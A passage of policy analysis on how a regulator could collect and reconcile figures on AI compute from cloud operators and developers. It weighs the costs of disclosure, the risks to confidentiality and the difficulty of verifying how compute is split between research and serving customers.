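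A useful reporting rule would have to specify who reports what, or a regulator could count the same chips several times. Cloud operators could report the chips they run and the customer for each large block, while developers report the compute they use and who supplies it. The regulator could then compare the two sets of figures. It would also have to specify whether it wanted peak capacity or computing actually done, because CoreWeave's prospectus put typical performance at only 35 to 45 percent of the theoretical maximum.

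Companies already know how many chips they operate and rent, so collecting the figures should cost little compared with the chips themselves. They would object more to the loss of secrecy. Rivals could learn how quickly a developer was expanding, suppliers could tell how badly it needed chips, and a list of sites could help an attacker choose a target. Confidential reports would reduce those risks but give outside researchers no new data. A compromise would be to publish only each developer's total, some months late. OpenAI has already published yearly capacity figures voluntarily, which suggests that at least one developer finds this kind of disclosure acceptable.

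The split of compute between research and serving customers would be the most valuable addition and the hardest to verify, because an auditor would need the developer's internal usage records.
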